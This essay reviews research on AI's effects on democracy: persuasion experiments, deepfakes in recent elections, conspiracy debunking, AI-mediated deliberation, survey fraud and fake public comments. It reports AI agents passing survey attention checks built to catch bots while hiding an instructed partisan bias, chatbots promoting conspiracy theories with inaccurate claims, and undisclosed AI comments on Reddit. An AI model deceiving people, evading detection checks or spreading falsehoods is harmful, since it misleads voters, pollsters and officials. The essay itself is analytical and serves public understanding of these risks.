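People who use such answers may become more alike too. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write short stories, some with ideas from AI. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, but those stories resembled one another more. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept help that reduced the variety available to readers.

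Abiri and Towfigh (2026) argue in *Epistemic Subordination* that the problem begins with the training data. Most of it comes from the internet, where English-language and Western material dominates, so the models treat that material's assumptions as normal. Training then compresses the data into billions of numbers, which nobody can trace back to particular sources. Later adjustments to make a model safe or fair change its output but, they argue, leave the underlying knowledge the same.

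They fear that a religious school using an AI-assisted curriculum would also import secular Western reasoning. The school could choose its own books, but it could not afford to train its own leading model. They say most laws do not cover this harm because those laws address biased decisions or protect a person's right to speak. They want regulation to cover a model's training data, its design and the methods used to adjust it.

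The "majority" reflected in the models' default is the majority of online text more than the majority of humanity, since most people do not speak English. The essay's claim that later adjustments cannot fix the problem is also in tension with the remedies that Abiri and Towfigh recommend. One, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, changes the adjustment stage so that a model represents a range of human values. Another, by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, connects a general model to smaller ones trained on the knowledge and norms of particular communities. If these methods work well, the default is easier to reverse than the essay claims.

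### Can users, prompts and competition preserve variety?

Two people rarely ask a chatbot exactly the same thing. They supply different facts, push back on different points and may use competing products. A model can also change its answer a good deal on request. Investment Executive describes a Federal Reserve staff paper which found that models behave much like people in simple economic decisions, but their behaviour is easily altered. Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that a model's default answers to survey questions were closest to the opinions of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When asked to answer as someone from another country, the model gave answers closer to the opinions of people there, though it sometimes relied on stereotypes.

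This evidence makes uniformity look less inevitable, but answers can vary without being independent. Suppose a model's estimate of a share's value is typically wrong by $3, in the same direction for everyone who asks, and each user's wording adds an unrelated error of $4. The typical answer is then wrong by $5, and the correlation between users' errors is 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36. The average of 100 answers is still wrong by about $3. If less careful wording raises the users' error to $6, the answers vary more and the correlation falls to 0.2, but the average is no more accurate because the extra variation is only noise.

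The average improves if users add information the model lacks, or if they use different models that make different errors. If half the users relied on each of two models, and the models' $3 errors were unrelated, the average would be off by about $2.20. The overlap Kim and colleagues found suggests that the real gain from using different models would be smaller.

People can also record their own judgement before they consult a model. An investment committee could have each member write down an estimate first, and each judge on a panel could write down a provisional view of the case. If the model's answer then differs from most of theirs, they have a reason to look again at the evidence. If they had asked the model first, they might never have known that their own views differed from its answer.

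## Persuasion by chatbots and its effect on elections

Chatbots can be instructed to argue for a candidate or a policy, and in experiments a few minutes of such conversation shifts many people's opinions. These results do not directly predict the effect on votes, because researchers pay participants to read and reply, while a campaign has to compete for voters' attention.

### How researchers measure persuasion

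In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. They are then randomly assigned to a chatbot that argues for the statement or to a control group, which may chat about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the chatbot group ends at 56 and the control group at 46, the effect is 10 points. Because assignment is random, differences in age or party between the groups should roughly cancel out.

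An effect of 10 points may mean that everyone moved by 10 points, not that one person in ten changed sides. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 still disagrees with the statement, so some researchers also count how many people cross the midpoint. They survey participants again weeks later to see how much of the change lasts.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments of this kind. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. An earlier, smaller American experiment, reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues,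 2025), found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

Hackenburg and his colleagues then varied the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (freely downloadable models) | 2.3 |
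| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each listener, the method many people had feared, made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Picking among draft replies helped more, raising the effect of a small free model from about 6 points to 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without using a large company's model or submitting to its safeguards.

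Models persuaded mainly by supplying many claims that sounded factual. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift in opinion of about 0.3 points. But the models became less accurate as they supplied more claims. Across all the models, 81 per cent of claims were accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, but that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

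The errors do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The errors may occur because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

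### Voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump, although the health site The Doctor Will See You Now puts that shift at 1.5 points. The same site says the pro-Harris effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

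Lin and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, and the shifts averaged about ten points. Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about Trump and Harris. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* that about a third of the change remained weeks later.

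The researchers had told the chatbots to rely on facts, yet in all three countries the ones that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) attribute such differences to imbalances in the models' knowledge. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would recur in a real campaign. The American result also comes from models available in 2024.

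### AI against debate champions and canvassers

These experiments compared chatbots with silence, small talk or advertisements. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with skilled people. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The debaters, who competed for bonuses of up to £1,000, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, shifted opinions by 6.9 points, 5.9 fewer than AI.

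The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any moment in their earlier conversations. After about eight hours of this coaching, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

Speed seems to explain the AI's advantage. A debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The experiment may exaggerate the gap, because it did not let people paste in prepared text, which a real campaign worker could do.

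AI also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average donation by about 21p, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7p.

In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

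### From a conversation to a vote

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. A voter has to receive a message and then accept it. The experiments above mostly measure acceptance, because everyone receives the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measured both steps. Its chatbot argued that immigrants without legal status should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation and was still up by about 5 points roughly a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well. These figures are changes in the share of people who support the policy, so they are closer to votes than a shift on a 100-point scale.

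The chatbot was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human than when it said it was AI. A law requiring AI to identify itself, as Harari proposes, might therefore do little to make it less persuasive.

Chen and his colleagues also advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, and offered $1 to anyone who talked to it. The advertisement reached 8,253 people, but only 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages.

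Suppose a state has 4 million voters, and a campaign shows this advertisement to half of them about a month before the election. If about 0.9 per cent respond, the campaign gets about 17,700 conversations. If 5 per cent of those people, or 885, later switch from the rival to the campaign's candidate, the margin moves by 0.04 percentage points. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. By comparison, Trump won Michigan by 1.4 points in 2024.

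| Change to the assumptions | Conversations | Voters who switch | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17,700 | 885 | 0.04 points |
| The advertisement reaches every voter | 35,400 | 1,770 | 0.09 points |
| The effect does not fade (13 per cent switch) | 17,700 | 2,300 | 0.12 points |
| One voter in five has a conversation | 800,000 | 40,000 | 2 points |

The result depends most on how many people talk to the chatbot. A chatbot that persuaded everyone it talked to would have only 20 times the effect, and would still move the margin by less than one point. If everyone who saw the advertisement started a conversation, the effect would be about 113 times as large.

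The example probably overstates the campaign's effect in other ways too. It counts a change of mind about college fees as a change of vote, although Lin's results suggest that American voters' views of candidates are hard to move. Chen and colleagues noticed that paid survey participants engaged more with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta. In most of the experiments, nobody argued for the other side. In an election, the rival campaign may run a chatbot too, and the two effects would partly cancel out. In 2018 Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on advertising, canvassing and other campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on voters' choices was zero.

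Chen and his colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs a campaign $48 to $74 per vote, and a video advertisement $100. But they assume that the chatbot works as well in real life as in the survey, and that the video works only 1 per cent as well as it did in the survey, which was the guess of the most pessimistic of 12 experts. With the experts' median guess of 14 per cent, the video would cost about $7 per vote.

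Voters may also turn to chatbots without seeing an advertisement. In a survey of American voters reported in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026), one in five planned to use AI to look into a race, and twice as many had already received election information through an AI search summary. If a widely used assistant favoured one candidate, the numbers could approach those in the last row of the table. However, a short answer about polling hours is much less persuasive than a 14-minute argument. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

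### The sceptics and the deepfakes of 2024

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm in a 2023 article for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They argued that more false content would make little difference, because most people see little of it and those who seek it out already have plenty. They also argued that more convincing fakes would have little effect, since people could already mislead effectively with simple edits or real pictures in a false context. They doubted that tailored messages would be much more persuasive than ordinary ones.

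The elections of 2024 gave them some support. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them, such as those in which campaigns had used AI for translation. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Britain's Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 during the European and French elections combined. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections.

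These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed, leave out private conversations with chatbots, and do not measure the effect on voters. They also come from 2024, when making realistic video took more skill than it does now, so the sceptics' argument about quality is the most out of date. Their doubts about tailored messages seem sound, given the gain of only 0.4 points in the British experiments. The low response to the Meta advertisement also fits their view that people's attention limits the effect more than the supply of content does.

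### The American midterms of November 2026

Campaigns used much more AI in the 2026 midterms than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. Advertisers spent more than $187 million showing them, compared with about $50,000 on such ads in 2024. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible.

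KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the money spent on these advertisements supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The Democrats Abdul El-Sayed and James Talarico both won. A Democratic strategist told KPBS that the advertisements were often too absurd to work. A programmer in Dallas remembered thinking that one was "so clearly fake", but could not remember what it was about.

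The defeats do not prove that the advertisements failed. Polls had predicted a Democratic landslide, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements. The results rule out an effect large enough to overcome the national trend in those races. They provide little evidence about chatbots, because most of the advertisements were ordinary one-way videos.

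US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to influence voters. Their efforts appeared minimal overall, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems. CNA cites the research firm Graphika, which found that three networks of false accounts linked to China drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Some operations may still be undiscovered.

Chatbots gave one fake video more credibility. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, someone posted the video, which was probably made with AI and falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its claims. A voter who doubted the video and asked one of those tools about it could have been wrongly told it was accurate.

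Chatbots handled older falsehoods better. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked popular chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently disputed these claims. Yet most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Chatbots also face a data void with a new video, because no reliable source has covered it yet.

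### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Producing relevant facts quickly also helps chatbots correct false beliefs. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered that evidence directly. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still that much lower two months later. About a quarter no longer thought the theory was more likely true than false. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated all but one true.

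A person who believes the moon landing was faked often knows more details about it than a friend who doesn't. If the believer asks about a particular shadow in a photograph, the friend may only be able to offer general reassurance, but a chatbot can usually find the explanation.

The effect has held up in later experiments by an overlapping team. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that a debunking conversation reduced belief by about 11 to 13 points in three experiments with versions of GPT-4o. The participants were unsure about a theory, whereas those in the 2024 study believed theirs. All the participants had agreed to take part in a paid study. Outside such studies, committed believers may never start the conversation, a difficulty that debunking shares with campaigning.

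### Does the same ability serve lies?

Costello and his colleagues also instructed chatbots to argue for the conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one. The difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. The standard version, with safeguards, promoted the theories almost as readily and about as effectively. Participants rated the chatbots that promoted theories as more informative than the ones that debunked them.

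People seem unable to notice falsehoods during a conversation. In the experiments with debaters, participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

Debunking was, however, more likely to change beliefs substantially, moving 16 per cent of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent when the chatbot promoted the theory. It also had a much larger effect on which posts people said they would share, perhaps because people will half-believe something in private but don't want to look foolish in public. When a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims, the participants it had misled ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. That correction came immediately and answered each false claim, which rarely happens during an election.

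The most effective safeguard, telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments, cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.6 but hardly weakened debunking. The chatbot could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and omitting their context, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence would find little to correct.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when the researchers told them to promote it. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether persuasive AI moves people towards the truth therefore depends largely on how its developers build it, and someone who wants to deceive can choose a model that will comply.

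### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people who disagree find a position they can all accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system for this and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about reaching agreement through discussion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works.

1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
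2. A language model drafts a number of group statements, for example 32, that combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose the best drafts.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the members choose among them.

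The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2024, after testing the system on 5,734 UK residents. Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). They also rated the AI statements as clearer, more informative and fairer, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements incorporated minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. The main results held when the team repeated the process in an online citizens' assembly whose members reflected the UK population.

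A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead, since 50 per cent would be a tie. The human mediators were also participants in the study, not professionals. The results show that the system can write an acceptable summary in minutes, but not that it would outperform a skilled mediator who could question people and build trust.

Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion to aim at consensus. A system that searches for the wording most people will endorse may settle on something vague, and may hide a disagreement that the group ought to discuss. Members also never talk to one another, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so they can't ask an opponent what she meant or come to like her.

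More people could take part in a discussion run by AI than in an ordinary meeting, because a model can summarize thousands of opinions. But *Habermolt* (2026) notes that each person still has to read, write and come back for the next round. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted the technology. The people who stay away may hold different views from those who join, so a statement that every participant accepts could still misrepresent the public.

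## Machine participants in polls, consultations and online debate

Politicians learn about public opinion from polls, from comments sent to their offices and from what people post online. AI can now answer surveys, write to officials and post under invented names, so politicians can misjudge what the public wants even if AI hasn't changed any voter's mind.

In a poll, each respondent represents thousands of people, so thirty fake participants can matter in a sample of 1,500. An official who invites public comments wants facts and arguments she has missed, but she may also take a large number of comments as a sign of strong feeling. A campaign that wants to impress her by volume may need thousands of fake participants. On social media, readers form an impression from the posts and likes they happen to see.

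### An AI that answers surveys

Most online polls use panels of people who sign up to answer surveys for small payments. To weed out bots and careless members, pollsters add attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) tested whether an AI agent could pass these checks.

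His program reads each survey page, including pictures and video, and passes the questions to a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. For every survey, the program creates a fictional person with an age, education, income, home state and political party. The model answers as that person would and keeps track of its earlier answers. The program can also pause as if reading, move the mouse and type with occasional mistakes.

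Westwood had an AI answer 20 attention checks as each of 300 invented people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It declined nearly all tasks that few people could do, such as writing code in an old programming language. When Westwood told it to favour one party, it did so while still reporting the invented person's own party, which would make the bias harder to spot.

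To save time, he generated these answers without the part of the program that simulates mouse and keyboard use, so the pass rate shows that the answers look human but does not test the agent's behaviour on the page.

### How many false answers reverse a lead

In a poll of 1,500 people split 51% to 49%, the leader has 765 supporters and the other candidate has 735. An attacker who adds 30 false answers for the trailing candidate produces a tie, and one more reverses the lead. In general, reversing a lead requires slightly more false answers than the percentage lead multiplied by the sample size.

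AI answers can also distort a poll when nobody intends it. Without any partisan instruction, Westwood's AI chose the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 by 56.3 to 38.3 per cent. People who use such an agent only to collect survey payments would add answers with that 18-point lean to the poll.

| Genuine result among 1,500 people | False answers needed if all favour the trailing candidate | AI answers needed if they lean 18 points towards the trailing candidate |
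|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 31 (2% of the enlarged sample) | 167 (10%) |
| 52 to 48 | 61 (4%) | 334 (18%) |
| 55 to 45 | 151 (9%) | 834 (36%) |

Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign and found that between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed who was ahead.

If a candidate really leads by 51 to 49, about 22 per cent of random samples of 1,500 honest respondents will show the wrong candidate ahead by chance. Averaging ten such polls cuts that risk to under 1 per cent, but it does not cancel out false answers that all favour one side. Westwood calculates that fewer than 30 such answers in each of five polls could make a narrow lead in a ten-poll average look like a tie.

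An attacker who wants to get 31 false answers into a poll needs many more than 31 accounts, because the pollster chooses which panel members to invite. If the pollster picks at random from a panel of 100,000 active members, the attacker needs about 2,000 accounts to expect 31 places in the sample.

### What survey researchers found when they looked

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) mainly object, in *Reply to Westwood*, that completing one survey from a link is much easier than keeping many accounts active on a panel that tracks devices, answer histories and unusual patterns across its members. They published the reply themselves after the journal PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected it. One of them works for the survey platform Prolific and another used to advise it, but their main objection is sound. Their complaint that Westwood withheld his code is weaker, since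 he held back only the scripts that submit answers, to prevent misuse.

The best evidence on real panels comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people they had met in person, and kept the five that caught agents but rarely flagged people. One of the five examines typing rhythm, which Westwood's main tests left out. Of the 211 people, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6 per cent at Prolific to 41 per cent for a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

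The Mechanical Turk sample rated the acceptability of using AI to complete surveys at 2.33 on average, compared with 0.86 for the people tested in person. Excluding the answers flagged as suspect lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22.

The five tests caught every agent that ran without human help on an improved version of Westwood's instructions, and every agent that outside experts designed without knowing the tests. An expert who knew the tests built one that was never caught, though it didn't attempt the fifth test, a check by Google's reCAPTCHA software. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete each survey, which paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such agents are too expensive to be common. This is convincing for fraudsters who want the payment, but someone who wants to change a poll can afford a loss, since 31 answers would cost about $193, plus the cost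 of obtaining the accounts.

Prolific also funded a study of its own detection tool. The tool flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies but about 16 per cent of 400 answers from another company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Both studies suggest that contamination depends heavily on the supplier.

Surveys that anyone can join are much more exposed. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey from September 2025 that collected 32 responses in three weeks and then jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had produced most of them. But the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Litman traced many apparent bots to people abroad with poor English who were filling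 in surveys for money.

Genuine panel members may also use a chatbot for some of their thinking. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a small trial on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting does not prove that they used AI, but participants who did use it could give a pollster many versions of the same model's answer.

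### Recruiting from known addresses

Instead of relying on volunteers, a pollster can draw random addresses from a postal list and send each household a letter with a personal code. If she writes to 10,000 of 100 million addresses, an attacker who controls 1,000 addresses can expect 0.1 invitations, however many AI agents he runs. Westwood considers this kind of poll probably immune to the attack.

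Pollsters who recruit by letter know which households they invited, but not who answered. A recipient could still ask an AI agent to fill in the survey. Each recipient who did this would usually affect only one response, but if many used the same model, their responses would lean the same way. Recruiting by post also costs more and takes longer, which is why many pollsters use online panels.

### Who is behind a public comment

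Letters to an agency may look alike but have different origins. A resident may ask a chatbot to put her own view into words, which may let her take part despite poor English or little time. A campaign may instead invent a resident, or send a letter in a real resident's name without his consent, though he might agree with what it says.

An official can partly distinguish these cases by contacting the senders, but only if most people answer. Someone who used a chatbot to write a letter will confirm it, someone whose name was used without consent will deny it, and an invented person will not answer. If a campaign used a tenth of its names without consent, an official who called 30 randomly chosen senders would have a 96 per cent chance of reaching at least one such person.

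### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Fake comments were a large problem before generative AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them or charging them for faster delivery. Nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments it received were fake, according to the New York attorney general's investigation.

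*New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021) reports that an industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, all in favour of repealing net neutrality. The marketing companies it hired copied names and addresses from their own files and falsely said that those people had agreed to join. One company used details stolen in a data breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million comments that supported it.

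The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but three marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome, because the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, had already voted against the rules in 2015.

The industry campaign cost about 50 cents per fake comment. A chatbot can now word each one differently for less than a cent, so officials can no longer find fakes just by searching for repeated text. But campaigns still have to look elsewhere for the real names and addresses that make a comment hard to dismiss.

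### The campaign against Southern California's air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted seven to five to reject rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Board items usually attract a handful of comments, but the board had received more than 20,000 against this proposal through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for political campaigns.

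The agency's cybersecurity team contacted about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their comments and three said they knew nothing about them. The Los Angeles Times article *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that CiviClick's chief executive suggested those three might have forgotten. He said AI had not written the letters, although other parts of the product use it. He declined to explain how the company had produced them.

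Public records and CiviClick's own statements establish that the campaign sent the comments, and three people deny sending theirs. Nobody has shown that AI wrote the letters or that most of the senders had not agreed. Three denials out of five replies cannot support an estimate for 20,000 comments, especially when 97 per cent of the people contacted did not reply. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules, nevertheless describes all the comments as AI-generated in its press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

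The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of an earlier version of the story, describes other pressures. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. The consultant who ran the campaign says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules.

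Impersonation is better documented in a smaller case around San Francisco. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a similar rule on behalf of a business group, the Bay Area Council. Ten residents denied sending the letters in their names, according to a Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026). The regulator's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 around that time, but the council would not say what the money was for.

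The Southern California agency is considering a system to verify that commenters are human. This would stop simple bots but not a campaign that pays real people to pass the check. Officials can also reduce the incentive to submit fake comments by weighing the arguments made and measuring public support separately with a random survey.

### Coordinated AI accounts

Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same time. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, that swarms of AI agents could avoid this. Each agent would keep its own identity and memory, and write in its own style. The agents would pursue a common goal on several platforms, adjusting their posts to how people responded, with little human supervision. A few operators could then make it look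 as though many unconnected people had reached the same view.

An experiment on the discussion site Reddit suggests that individual AI-run accounts could pass as human. From late 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The researchers said in their draft paper that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments. The accounts did not work together as a swarm. The researchers dropped plans to publish after users objected to the deception.

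Most of the operations that investigators have exposed reached few people. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models. It rated none of them above 2 on a six-level scale of impact. Some had posted on several platforms, but none had spread into genuine communities. The China-linked networks active during the 2026 midterms also reached few people.

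Even a large influence operation can miss most of its intended audience. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with Twitter data to study Russia's campaign around the 2016 American election. They found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures to the Russian accounts, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

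These results are evidence against the idea that fake accounts already control public debate, but they do not refute the warning. Eady's study covers a campaign from before generative AI, and the operations that have been exposed may be the clumsier ones. Schroeder and colleagues describe a capability and its possible consequences, and acknowledge that its ultimate impact is not predetermined.

### Why a false majority matters

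A fake account can influence people without making a good argument, because people are influenced by what others seem to think. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a news site where users vote comments up or down. They gave randomly chosen comments one fake vote, either up or down. A fake up-vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up, and raised its final score by 25 per cent on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

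Beliefs about the majority can also change what people do offline. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of them the true level of support, without any information about the merits of women working, and those men were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. A false majority could similarly discourage people from acting on their views.

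Suppose 6,000 of a town's 10,000 residents support a homeless shelter and 4,000 oppose it. Twelve supporters and eight opponents post about it online. Someone adds 20 AI accounts that oppose the shelter, so 28 of the 40 people who seem to be posting are against it. Six of the twelve supporters decide they are outnumbered and stop posting. If the platform then deletes the AI accounts, six supporters and eight opponents remain. Most of the residents still posting now oppose the shelter, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

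This spiral is not inevitable, because some people speak up when they feel outnumbered, and one visible ally can help. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after actors all gave the same obviously wrong answer. Participants repeated that answer about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one other person in the room answered correctly.

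The town council could also question 400 residents chosen at random from its address list. If support in the town were 60 per cent, the survey result would normally fall between 55 and 65 per cent. If the council published the result, the silent supporters would learn that they were in the majority and that their neighbours could learn this too.

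## Who pays for original information when AI supplies the answers

A town council can pay for a survey of residents out of taxes. A newspaper that finds the road contract on page 80 has to recover the reporter's wages from subscribers, advertisers or donors, but an AI assistant can repeat the finding to people who never visit the paper's website. Wikipedia and programming forums also need visitors, because some visitors become contributors. If AI answers replace enough visits, the sources those answers draw on could shrink.

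### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

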